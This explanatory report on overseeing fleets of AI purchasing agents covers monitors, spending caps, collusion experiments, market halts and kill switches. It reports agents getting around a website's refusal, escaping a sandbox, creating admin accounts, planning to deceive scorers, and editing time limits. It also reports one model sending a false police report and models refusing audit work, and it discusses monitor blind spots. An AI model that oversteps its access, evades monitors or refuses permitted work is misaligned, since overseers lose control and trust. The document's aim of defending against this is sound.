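Chetan Arora, the Monash University researcher, told The Indian Express that current monitors are likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, and approved tools used for a purpose nobody intended. They are also likely to miss agents editing their own logs, and coordination that is visible only across a group of agents. An agent's access can also grow gradually until it can do far more than anyone agreed to. Arora adds that a monitor can only be as good as the boundary it checks against. The retailer can use the constraints from its hazard analysis as that boundary. For instance, given the constraint "The gate must count goods already on order", the monitor can look for an approved order for goods that were already on their way.

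An agent that keeps trying after a refusal is one of the clearest warning signs. In June 2026 OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data. On 18 June an agent with a task about spending on medicines went to a government website for Medicare statistics, according to MundoNow's *AI Agents Tried to Bypass Official Government Websites* (2026). BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that, according to Australian officials, the site refused the agent's request and the agent then found a way around the restriction and reached non-public files. The site held aggregated statistics, and officials do not believe the agent saw personal medical information. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

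It is unclear whether the agent broke in. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the website and found that the site's code sent visitors to an entry point that required no login, so the agent may just have gone where the site directed it. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's activity logs, which could settle the question.

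A monitor could have raised an alert without settling this question. Arora argues that the system should have treated a refusal followed by another attempt as "a red flag, not routine background noise." An alert in June would have let a person check the logs that same day and, if necessary, contact the website's owner. Other cases suggest this would have been worthwhile. The research group Transluce found that OpenAI's agents had used real attack techniques against other websites in May and June, again while looking for ordinary data.

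The monitor should look for agents that pursue a refused result by a different route, which it can only do if the record includes refusals. If the gate rejects an order for 800 bags of coffee, for example, the monitor should flag an agent that tries to place the same order with another login, but not one that asks for 300 bags instead. An alert after every refusal would be useless, because agents often respond by looking for a safer route, which is what the retailer wants.

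### False alarms

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. If 1 in 50,000 of the retailer's 480,000 daily tool calls is harmful, there are 9.6 harmful calls a day on average. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would raise about 9 true alerts and 2,400 false ones each day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 200 hours, which is a full working day for 25 people.

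A second monitor can check just the calls the first one flagged. If it keeps 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones, about 8 true and 48 false alerts remain.

| Stage | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are true | Time to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first monitor | About 9 | About 2,400 | 0.4% | 200 hours |
| After the second monitor | About 8 | About 48 | 14% | Less than 5 hours |

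One employee could now do the work, and about one alert in seven would be real. But about two harmful calls a day would go unreviewed.

This calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent errors. If both run on similar models, the second may also flag harmless calls that the first flagged by mistake. If the second kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 2%, 480 would remain, or 40 hours of work. The harmful calls may not be independent either. If one misled agent makes all ten, the monitors could catch all of them or none.

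The second monitor also can't catch anything the first one misses. OpenAI's answer is to send the next layer a random 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. With the same approach, the retailer would have to review almost 24,000 more calls a day, which would include a missed harmful call about once every three weeks. That is too slow to prevent harm but useful for estimating how much the first monitor misses.

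The rates in this example are invented, and real monitors can do worse. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had five models search records of agents' work that human reviewers had labelled. When the researchers accepted false alarms on 5% of the harmless records, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on tasks and about 80% of cases of deliberate underperformance. Each record covered a whole task rather than a single tool call. If a monitor had the same 5% false alarm rate on the retailer's individual tool calls, it would produce 24,000 false alerts a day. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors look extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but do not seem practical where it is very important to catch nearly every case.

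Some alerts are also hard to classify as true or false. Google DeepMind had a prototype monitor review about a million programming tasks, and Diario TI reports that most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeager agents, not from hostile intent. If an overeager agent orders too much coffee, the retailer should still count the alert as true, because the extra coffee costs the same whatever the agent intended.

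### How quickly to review

OpenAI reviews its own programming agents' work after each session. The company says this monitoring covers about 99.9% of the agents' traffic and that the review arrives about 30 minutes after a session ends, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*. By then, the company may already have added the agent's code to its software.

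The 99.9% is OpenAI's own figure. METR and Redwood Research, which tested an earlier version of the system in July and August 2026, found that it may have missed about 10% of the traffic it was meant to review between May and July. The two figures may refer to different periods, but the gap is a good reason for the retailer to compare the number of tool calls in its own record with the number the monitor reviewed.

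A review that begins when the agent finishes also catches problems much later on long tasks. If an agent makes a harmful call in the first minute of a six-hour task, the review won't begin until almost six hours later. OpenAI now reviews its programming agents at the end of each turn and whenever they condense their earlier work to free up memory. It is moving towards reviews at most 30 minutes apart, NDTV Profit reports.

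In 30 minutes, the retailer's agents could place 120 orders worth up to $600,000. Whether a 30-minute review is too slow depends on how long the retailer can undo an order. If an employee responds within an hour of the review and cancelling takes another 10 minutes, the whole process takes up to 100 minutes, which is fast enough if suppliers accept cancellations for a day. But if the agent is paying a new bank account and the money is gone within seconds, the review has to be a gate, meaning that it happens before the action and can block it. The same is true of deletions without a backup and confidential messages to outsiders.

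Fast detection also doesn't guarantee a fast response. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes during the September escape from OpenAI's sandbox, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run still allegedly went on for two hours. Slow detection can be far worse. One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company discovered it 72 days later.

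### Who receives the alert

An alert has to reach somebody who is awake, understands it and has the authority to suspend the agent. OpenAI sends its most urgent alerts to its security and training teams. Diario TI reports that outside OpenAI's most advanced training runs, alerts reach people only during working hours, and that the company has switched off such notifications for its internal programming agents. At Anthropic, people review about thirty summaries a week.

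The retailer's agents work around the clock, so at night the retailer needs either an employee on call or much lower order limits. Alerts should go to someone other than the purchasing manager, whose bonus depends on low prices. They should include the tool calls and refusals that triggered them, because an employee who sees only a summary has to trust the model that wrote it.

### Where monitoring is worth its cost

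Close monitoring of every agent could cost as much as running the agents. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* acknowledges this and proposes deciding how much to monitor by three factors. *Stakes* are how serious a failure would be. *Reversibility* is how easily someone can undo it. *Affordances*, or reach, are what the agent's design enables it to do, such as choosing its own tools or remembering earlier sessions. The retailer could apply the scheme like this:

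| Task | Stakes | Reversible? | Reach | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare coffee prices | Low | Yes | Search only | Daily review of a sample |
| Reorder from a usual supplier | Medium | For a day | One product, approved suppliers | Review of every order within 30 minutes |
| Pay a new supplier | High | No | Payments | Review before the payment |
| Negotiate a yearly contract | High | Partly | Messages, documents, memory of earlier talks | Continuous review, and a person signs |

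The scheme is sensible, but classifications can be wrong. Partnership on AI classifies sandbox work as reversible, but the July attack on Hugging Face began in sandboxes. An agent that only compares prices can also affect more than it appears to if it can find a login for the ordering system.

The computing cost of monitoring depends heavily on the design. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic's classifiers for detecting forbidden model outputs originally increased computing costs by 23%. Anthropic cut the increase to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more expensive one only on what the light check flagged.

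The retailer can estimate its own cost in the same way. Suppose a thorough review of a tool call costs as much as the call itself, and a light check costs 1% as much. Reviewing every call thoroughly would double the bill. Running the light check on every call and thoroughly reviewing the 0.5% it flags would add about 1.5%. Adding OpenAI's random 5% sample would raise this to about 6.5%, so most of the added cost would go towards finding what the light check misses. The random sample may still be worth paying for on riskier tasks, since without it the retailer can't tell whether the light check works.

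Cost therefore seems a weak argument against monitoring agents, though it is a stronger one against monitoring them all in the same way. OpenAI has gone further than this scheme would require. It monitors every use of tools by Astra's customers, which it says takes significant computing power.

### Whether AI should watch AI

Most of these designs use one AI model to watch another, and the main argument for this is the volume of data. Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators of the July attack, said there was too much data to understand without AI. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors, often built from an AI developer's own models, are now the main oversight of the agents the developer uses internally.

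The technology writer Simon Willison is sceptical of using models to monitor agents, because a malicious agent may suspect that another model is watching and try to deceive it, as the agents in July planned to do with their scorer. He would rather rely on detailed network logs and conventional analysis tools, and he thinks neither OpenAI nor Anthropic watched its network traffic carefully enough. A test in March 2026 supports his worry about deception. A METR researcher tested part of Anthropic's monitoring, and very basic attempts at manipulation fooled the monitors.

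AI monitors also have more ordinary weaknesses. Arora says they rarely get clear instructions about what to look for. Hall and Thompson could not use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5 as auditors with their standard prompt because both models refused to review the records. An AI monitor that shares the agents' blind spots will also tend to miss the same mistakes.

Network logs avoid most of these problems, but they can't replace reading the messages. They can show that an agent contacted a supplier it had no reason to contact, but not that an agent promised a supplier next year's business in return for a discount this week. Nobody at the retailer could read every message, so without an AI monitor there would be almost no monitoring for that kind of harm.

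The two sides disagree more about how much should depend on AI than about whether to use it. Apollo Research's product Watcher checks programming agents' actions before they run. It starts with a quick general check, passes suspicious actions to a stronger monitor, and can then block them or ask a person, which leaves room for human judgment. Apollo sells Watcher, so it has a financial reason to express confidence in this approach.

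The retailer could use fixed rules to check its logs for anything it can state as a fact, such as a payment to an unconfirmed account, and use AI monitors to assess the meaning of text. Alerts from the fixed rules about serious hazards should go straight to a person, because if an AI monitor could dismiss them, an agent that deceived the monitor would get past both checks.

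## Checks on the group of agents as a whole

A *group-level check* examines the combined behaviour of many agents, such as their total spending or how many of them do the same thing at once. A monitor that reviews one agent's record at a time would miss the 40 duplicate coffee orders, because the surplus appears only in the total. MAS-Guard and QuadSentinel examine messages between agents, but they mostly judge one message or action at a time.

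### Harms that no single record shows

Errors can spread because agents treat what other agents have written as evidence. Suppose one agent misreads a supplier's email and writes in the shared product catalogue that the supplier has stopped selling coffee filters. Four others read the note, buy filters elsewhere and add notes explaining why. The next agent finds five notes that agree, although all five come from one misread email. Lotfi and Karim warn that agents working together can amplify one another's errors or get into loops that use up a shared budget. They also cite research in which a malicious instruction spread from agent to agent like a virus, even though the agents did not share all their messages.

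How far an error spreads depends on how many other agents each affected agent misleads. If each misleads two, the error could reach all 40 agents within five rounds. If the average is one half, the error reaches only about two agents, including the first. To keep the number low, the retailer can require every note to name its original source and have the gate count notes with the same source as one. The retailer can also monitor the risk by counting how many agents act on a new note before any record from outside the group confirms it.

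Agents can also make the same mistake without communicating. If all 40 run on the same model and read the same report of frost in Brazil, they may all decide within minutes to stock up on coffee. If they buy enough to raise the price, the rise looks like proof that coffee is getting scarce.

The warning sign here is similar actions close together in time, and the retailer can calculate how unusual they are. Suppose the agents place 40 orders an hour, spread evenly over 200 products. The expected number of coffee orders in any ten minutes is then 40 ÷ 6 ÷ 200, or about 0.03. If the retailer counts orders in ten-minute blocks and sets an alarm for the third order of the same product, chance alone would trigger it only about once every six days across all 200 products. When the alarm goes off for coffee, the retailer has ordered at most $15,000 worth instead of $200,000. Real orders bunch together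 before holidays, so each product needs its own threshold.

The simplest remedy is to make one agent responsible for each product, which also prevents duplicate orders. Otherwise, each agent could wait a random time of up to an hour before reacting to low stock. If the stock record includes goods on order, most agents would then see the first agent's order before placing their own.

Unapproved communication leaves traces in the services that agents share. One agent writes something, and others that have no approved link to it read it soon afterwards. The retailer can use these pairs of writes and reads to map who communicates with whom. A map of the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in July 2026 would have shown one coordinating agent at the centre. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. In a random sample of 30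 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it.

These agents wrote openly about the attack in their reasoning, so Chetan Arora overstated the case when he told The Indian Express that none of them looked suspicious individually. Still, a map is useful because nobody needs to read the agents' text to draw it. It does require a separate login for each agent, since agents that share a login all look like a single user.

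The retailer can calculate most of these signs from its existing log of tool calls, without a language model. Suppliers' prices are included because they are the main evidence of collusion.

| Sign | What to count | What it may reveal | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who communicates with whom | New pairs in which one agent reads what another wrote | Unapproved communication, spreading errors | Separate storage areas, no writing without approval |
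| Use of shared services | Each agent's requests to the catalogue and stock record | An improvised message board, a loop | A limit on requests |
| Similarity and timing | Orders for one product within ten minutes | Herding | A pause on that product |
| Total spending | Approved orders and open offers in the past hour | Herding, loops | A group cap |
| Load | Messages for each completed order | Agents negotiating in circles | A limit on messages |
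| Suppliers' prices | Quotes compared with the suppliers' likely costs | Collusion | Sealed quotes, new suppliers |

### A spending cap for all 40 agents

The retailer's limits on individual agents still allow the group to spend 40 × 6 × $5,000 = $1.2 million an hour. Suppose the retailer adds a group cap of $300,000 an hour. Agents spending at the full rate would reach the cap after 15 minutes, and the gate would then reject every further order. If employees need half an hour to intervene, the cap cuts the exposure from $600,000 to $300,000. It should rarely block normal orders, because 40 orders an hour, nine in ten of them below $1,000, total at most $56,000.

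The gate should apply the cap to spending over the previous 60 minutes. If the count restarted every hour, the agents could spend $300,000 between 9:45 and 10:00 and another $300,000 by 10:15. Even counted over the previous 60 minutes, the cap would allow $7.2 million a day if nobody reacted, so once the agents reach it, orders should stay blocked until an employee has found out why. The gate also has to reserve the money when it approves an order, or two agents could both claim the last $5,000.

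The group cap would not have stopped the 40 coffee orders, because they total only $200,000. To stop them, the retailer also needs a daily cap on each product, such as $10,000 for coffee.

A group cap also creates a new way for agents to block one another. Ten faulty agents that each spend $30,000 an hour would use up the whole cap within an hour and block the other 30. The retailer could reserve part of the cap for products that are about to run out. Each agent still needs its own limit, because otherwise a single agent could use up the cap.

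### What a sudden halt does to half-made agreements

A cap can take effect partway through a transaction. Suppose an agent has bought $5,000 worth of coffee from an importer and is about to book the truck when the gate starts to reject orders. The retailer now owes money for coffee that it has no way to collect. If a supplier requires a deposit, the gate could stop the agent after it pays the deposit but before it places the order, and the retailer might lose that money.

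Open offers are a larger problem because suppliers can accept them after the halt. If each of the 40 agents has three open offers of $5,000, the retailer could owe another $600,000 on top of the spending counted toward the cap. It could count every open offer as money already spent, but its agents would then reach the cap much sooner. Or it could make every offer subject to final confirmation by the gate, so that no offer binds it during a halt. Suppliers would probably dislike holding stock for a customer that can still withdraw, and they might charge more.

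A halt in two steps does less damage. At $200,000, the gate could stop agents from starting new negotiations but let them complete agreements already reached. At full rate, this leaves five minutes before the cap, which is enough time for software to book a truck. The gate could then withdraw the remaining offers and send each supplier's agent a standard notice that the retailer has paused, so that those agents stop negotiating.

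### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Stock exchanges have long experience in halting many automated traders at once. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

Investors were already nervous about Greece that day. At 2:32 pm an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the report, as quoted by the journalist Kevin Drum (2010), the firm's selling program was set to target 9% of trading volume, regardless of price or time.

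Fast automated traders bought many of the contracts at first. After several minutes they started to sell, often to one another, and the same contracts changed hands repeatedly. In about 15 seconds, these traders exchanged 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to the report's figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

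The 9% rule turned this into a feedback loop. At 9% of volume, these 27,000 trades alone would have led the program to sell about 2,400 more contracts, although the fast traders had been willing to keep only 200. A rule based on volume relies on busy trading being a sign of plenty of buyers, which it was not here. In *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle concludes that the surge in volume sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on prices. He also thinks that the fast traders' holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash. The E-Mini fell by 5%, and a large fund that tracks the same index fell by 6%.

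The retailer could check its own agents for a gap like the one between 27,000 trades and 200 contracts kept. If its agents normally exchange 50 messages with suppliers for each completed order and that number rises to 2,000, they may be negotiating without getting closer to a deal. The agents should also never buy faster just because a market is busy.

At 2:45:28, software at the futures exchange CME paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased, more buyers had appeared, and prices stabilised and then rose. The market recovered even though the original program, the large seller, kept selling until 2:51. The pause probably broke the loop between the fast traders and gave others time to place new orders. One case can't prove this, because low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an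 official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well, but that five seconds might be too short if important news broke.

The pause covered only the E-Mini. At about 2:45, buyers also became scarce in the markets for individual shares and funds. The official summary, reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), describes falls across almost 8,000 securities. In the worst cases, trades happened at placeholder prices that dealers had posted only because the rules required a quote. The retailer could have the same problem if it halted coffee orders and its agents responded to the shortage by buying far too much tea.

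### Price bands and their side effects

After the crash, the SEC and the exchanges introduced pauses in the trading of individual shares. They later replaced these with *price bands* under a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD). According to the LULD Plan, the bands lie above and below a reference price, which is normally the average over the previous five minutes. With a band of 10%, for example, a share that has averaged $50 can trade only between $45 and $55. The scheme also includes trading pauses, so that a justified price change can still happen.

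The bands seem to help. In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, Hughes, Ritter and Zhang found that large, short-lived price jumps were less frequent under the bands than before individual shares had any limits. They also found some evidence that the bands worked better than the earlier pauses. Both findings compare different periods, so calmer markets could explain part of the improvement.

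The same rules severely disrupted trading on 24 August 2015. After overnight losses in Asian markets, they triggered more than 1,300 halts in hundreds of securities, according to ICI, the trade association of US investment funds. Some halts came within a minute of trading reopening. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the pauses in exchange-traded funds to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of traders willing to buy and sell. A halt doesn't bring those traders back by itself. In *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, the New York Stock Exchange proposed longer halts where buy and sell orders were still out of balance, and price bands that apply as soon as trading reopens.

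Many pauses were also unnecessary. When a share had no trades in the opening auction, the scheme needed another reference price for the start of the day. Hughes reports in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan* that pauses fell by more than 75% after a change in how the scheme chose that price. A poor reference point could also set off the retailer's alarms unnecessarily. For example, an alarm that compares Monday morning's orders with Sunday night's will go off every week.

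A threshold can make the event it guards against more likely. In a model described by MIT Sloan, prices become more volatile as a market nears the point where trading halts, partly because investors know that a halt would trap them in their positions. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, and the evidence for it from real markets is mixed. Similarly, purchasing agents that see that $280,000 of a $300,000 cap has been used could hurry to place their orders before the rest is gone. The retailer can avoid this by hiding the running total from them, although they may learn roughly where the cap is from the orders it blocks.

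The retailer could protect itself against sudden mistakes with its own price band, such as one that rejects any coffee price more than 10% above the past month's average. But if suppliers raised their prices by 1% a week, the average would rise with them and the band would never block an order. The band also wouldn't detect a price that has been too high all along.

### Experiments on price collusion

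In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether pricing agents would keep prices high without any instruction to do so. Two agents, each running on GPT-4, set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. In every round, each agent saw both sides' recent prices and its own sales and profits. It could leave notes for itself but could not contact the other agent, and it was not told that its competitor was a computer.

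The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority. One also told the agent not to do anything to undermine profitability, while the other included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. The price would have been 1.47 under ordinary competition and 1.92 under a monopoly. Agents given the reminder still charged 1.69 on average in the last 50 rounds. The others charged considerably more, sometimes above the monopoly price.

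Because GPT-4 is an old model, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive level. If the retailer's suppliers charged the same markup, about $900 of every $5,000 order would be overcharge. None of the retailer's individual limits would detect the overcharge, because each order would be for goods the retailer needs at the going rate.

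Fish and colleagues also looked for the cause of the high prices in the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the run continue. Prices were substantially higher than without the replacement. Concern about price wars is therefore one cause of the high prices, though its rarity in the plans suggests there are others. The agents also tended to answer a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds, as if to punish it.

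Better instructions did not reliably fix the problem. When the researchers told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make a rational seller more willing to undercut, the average price stayed at about 1.69. Asking the model did not help either, because GPT-4 told a user that it would not help sellers collude. So a company can end up with colluding agents without wanting to. Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice, quoted by Fish and colleagues, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." This also matters to the retailer if it uses agents to set its own shop prices.

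The experiments leave out much of a real market, such as new competitors and sellers who talk to their customers. Most involved only two sellers, and other simulations found that collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows. One of Fish and colleagues' results also suggests that collusion may be fragile. When they paired agents with different instructions, both kept prices above the competitive level, but the one that charged less earned more. A supplier that noticed this would have a reason to lower its prices.

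Sellers can also collude by dividing a market among themselves. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms with lasting memory came to specialise in different goods without communicating directly. A retailer would see the same supplier always win the orders for a product while the others quote high prices. If suppliers were colluding on price instead, the retailer would see one supplier cut its price, the others follow, and all return to the old price within days although costs had not changed. Ordinary sales promotions can look similar, so neither pattern proves collusion.

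A sensible response is to ask a supplier outside the usual group for a quote. The retailer can also keep quotes sealed and the winning price secret, because a supplier can't punish a price cut it doesn't see. *Institutional AI* notes that collusion between simpler learning algorithms depends on how well sellers can observe one another.

Sealed bids are not enough if bidders learn the results. Fish and colleagues also ran auctions in which two agents bid for an item that both valued equally, and told them afterwards what bid would have been enough to win. When reminded that lower bids bring higher profits, the agents each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% when reminded that higher bids win more often. The extra profit came out of the auctioneer's revenue. In a purchasing auction, the retailer would be the auctioneer, and suppliers would gain by bidding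 high.

### When the other agents belong to someone else

The retailer can see every message that a supplier's agent sends it, as well as the agent's prices, response times and deliveries. It can't see the agent's model, memory, tools or instructions, or what the agent offers other customers. In the Agent2Agent protocol, an agent presents a card that lists its abilities, but Lotfi and Karim point out that nothing in the protocol verifies the list. Arora says there are no good tools yet for watching an interaction between two organisations' agents.

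Persistent identifiers would help if they linked each agent to its legal owner. A retailer might discover that three suppliers whose agents seem to compete belong to one company, or that all of them rent the same pricing service. This would show the retailer which agents to check for collusion, though not whether they collude.

Shared logs would let two companies combine their records of a conversation. If the retailer and a supplier both recorded the same transaction number, they could trace a duplicate delivery to the message that caused it. Lotfi and Karim note that identifiers and activity logs are neither standard nor mandatory, and that they cost money and reduce privacy. Shared logs could also help sellers collude by revealing everyone's prices, so competing suppliers should not be able to read one another's entries.

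A market operator could read all the agents' records on everyone's behalf. It would notice if five suppliers raised their prices in sequence, or if a group of agents bought and resold the same goods among themselves. A retailer that sees only its own purchases might notice neither. But the operator needs access to a lot of confidential information, and it has to be independent of the sellers who pay it fees.

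### Proposals for governed agent markets

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes how such a market might work. Besides collusion, the researchers are concerned that people might not immediately recognise artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task people routinely do. They think it may first appear as a network of specialised agents, none of which has such broad abilities alone, so no single agent would stand out.

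One proposal is for agents to trade in a market with four layers of protection: rules built into the market, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. A coffee supplier's agent, for example, would have to register an identity tied to its legal owner before selling there. Its transactions would go into a log that nobody can alter. It would also deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes work, and would lose the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

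If activity became abnormal, the market would respond in steps. It could raise fees or slow the fastest agents, and in an emergency it could pause all but essential activity until someone had identified the problem. A tiny charge on each interaction could discourage agents from flooding one another with offers.

The less often the overseer detects cheating, the larger the bond must be to deter it. Suppose a supplier's agent can gain $2,000 by delivering cheaper coffee than it promised. If the overseer catches half of such cases, a bond of more than $4,000 makes cheating unprofitable on average. If it catches one in ten, the bond must exceed $20,000, which could keep small honest suppliers out of the market. An overseer that wrongly confiscates bonds would also drive honest suppliers away.

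It is difficult to choose how separate the market should be from the rest of the economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explains that strong insulation could keep a crash among agents from spreading to the human economy. But the retailer's agents have to buy real coffee with real money. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem, since every connection that makes the market useful can also let harm out. They favour a boundary with a limited number of monitored and gated connections, but admit that human reviewers at those gates could face more transactions than they can handle.

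Tomašev and colleagues have not tested their proposed framework. They expect it to be robust if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated, but that condition is hard to meet. Bonds, reputations and access rights would all rely on the same identity register, so one break-in there could defeat all three. Several layers would also use AI judges or monitors, which could fail together because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

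Halts also depend on agents not learning to stay just below the thresholds. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to try this, so they want the market to keep its triggers secret and change them. Honest traders would then also find it harder to plan for halts, and more of them would have unfinished agreements when trading stopped.

The market must also attract careful participants. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless competitors could undercut it. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay more for certified agents, but a retailer that chooses suppliers mainly on price might not. Finally, the operator must be trustworthy. A company or group of agents that took control of the central register and the halt mechanism could switch off the protections or use them against competitors.

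Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed, and they recommend starting with narrow, controllable markets. The retailer and a few willing suppliers could try such a market for one cheap product, like printer paper. Even a small trial would show whether suppliers would post bonds and open their records to an operator.

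## Stopping agents and handing over to people

When the retailer's spending reaches the group cap, the gate rejects further orders, but the 40 agents keep running and can still write to suppliers and to one another. To end that activity, the retailer needs a way to stop the agents, and it has to decide in advance who may use it, how much it shuts down and what happens afterwards.

### Triggers, authority and reach

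Software can stop agents automatically in some cases. It could suspend an agent that retries a refused order with a different login, or suspend the whole group if the monitor stops reporting. Employees also need a way to stop the agents when they notice a problem that no rule covers, such as a supplier phoning to ask why it has received 300 messages that morning.

Any employee on duty should be able to order a stop, but only a few named people should be able to lift one. A mistaken stop usually delays the retailer only briefly, so there is little reason to make anyone ask permission first.

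| Reach | Example of a trigger | Who may order it | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | A supplier's bank details changed that morning | The gate | The order waits and the agent carries on |
| One agent | The agent retries a refused order with another login | The monitor or any employee | The agent can neither order nor send messages |
| An agent and its sub-agents | The agent starts more sub-agents than it may | The monitor or any employee | None of them can act, and the retailer takes over their open tasks |
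| The whole group | Spending reaches the group cap, or the monitor goes silent | Software or any employee | No new negotiations, and a simple rule reorders essential goods |

Stopping an agent but not its sub-agents may achieve very little, since the sub-agents already have their instructions. The retailer therefore needs a record of which agent started which. If each sub-agent's login depends on its parent's, cancelling the parent's login stops them all.

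A *safe state* is a condition in which agents can be held without causing further harm. Reaching one usually takes more than switching everything off. The retailer still has to collect and pay for goods it has already bought, and it should keep the agents' records and memory, which may be the only evidence of what went wrong. A safe state can have a time limit. If the shelves hold a week's supply of coffee, suspending coffee orders is safe for less than a week, unless the simple reordering rule takes over.

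The first stop may also be too narrow. OpenAI began on 19 July 2026 by stopping the hacking tests that were running. On 20 July it blocked the test from starting and, at first, cut off all outgoing network access for the research environment where the agents ran. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, but found one more version four days later. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt tests by type of agent, task or workload. The retailer could prepare for the same problem by listing everything that runs on the purchasing agents' model, including agents in other departments.

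### Stops that work without the agent's cooperation

In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested the AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research. Users could set a time limit for its experiments. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study published by the research institute Data & Society, gives this as an example of an agent getting round a constraint to finish its task. The system could have done this without any wish to avoid being stopped, since the limit was an obstacle to its task and was in a place it could edit.

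A stop message has the same weakness, because it works only if the agent obeys. The retailer should instead cut off things the agent needs and cannot replace. Since the gate is the only route to the ordering system, one switch there can stop all orders even while the agents are running. Blocking outgoing network traffic stops their messages to suppliers. If both fail, the cloud company can shut down the computers the agents run on.

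Cancelling an agent's logins may not be enough to stop it. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The agents had also obtained the means to issue themselves new administrator logins, so cancelling the old ones would not have kept them out.

The people who operate the stop also need their own route to it. If the on-call employee has to log in through a system that the agents can reach, one break-in can give the agents access and lock the employee out. A separate account used only for this purpose avoids the problem.

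### Permission that lapses

A stop command may never arrive, for instance because the network is down or nobody knows there is anything to stop. To guard against this, the retailer can let its agents place orders for only 10 minutes at a time. A separate service renews this permission while all is well. If no renewal arrives, the gate rejects the agents' orders. Trains have long used the same idea in the dead man's handle, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

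In the worst case, contact fails just after a renewal and all 40 agents spend at their full rate until the permission runs out:

40 × 6 × $5,000 × 1/6 hour = $200,000.

The retailer had $600,000 at risk when it relied on employees to intervene within half an hour. Here, the agent's permission expires without anyone having to notice a problem. The gate must keep the time, because an agent that controlled the clock could extend its own permission.

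The conditions for renewal matter more than the length of the period. A service that renews permission unconditionally stops the agents only when the service itself fails. The retailer's service could require that the monitor has reported in the past few minutes, that the log is accepting entries, and that an employee on duty has recently confirmed they can be reached. The agents would then lose their permission whenever one of these checks stopped working. The service would still renew permission for agents whose misbehavior went undetected, so the retailer also needs the other kinds of stop.

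Shorter periods cause more false stops. A one-minute period would cut the exposure to $20,000, but a network fault of a minute or two would halt all purchasing. Suppose the retailer keeps the 10-minute period and one renewal in a hundred fails to arrive. With one renewal every 10 minutes, the agents would stop by mistake about 1.4 times a day. If the service sends a renewal every five minutes instead, two in a row have to fail before the agents stop, which would happen about once in five weeks. That estimate is probably optimistic, because a network fault that blocks one renewal often blocks the next.

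### False stops and late stops

The retailer has to decide how sure it should be that an alert is real before it stops anything. Suppose pausing all 40 agents for an hour costs $2,000 in lost discounts and staff time, and letting a real failure run for that hour costs $100,000. Pausing is then cheaper on average if the alert has more than a 2% chance of being real.

By that standard, the retailer should pause for almost every alert that its second monitor passes on, since about one in seven is real. But there are about 56 such alerts a day, so stopping the whole group for five minutes each time would idle it for 280 minutes, or 19% of the day. Pausing only the agent that caused the alert would take up about 0.5% of the group's working time. So it makes sense to stop one agent on weak evidence, and to stop the whole group only when there are signs that the problem is shared, such as an unapproved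 message board.

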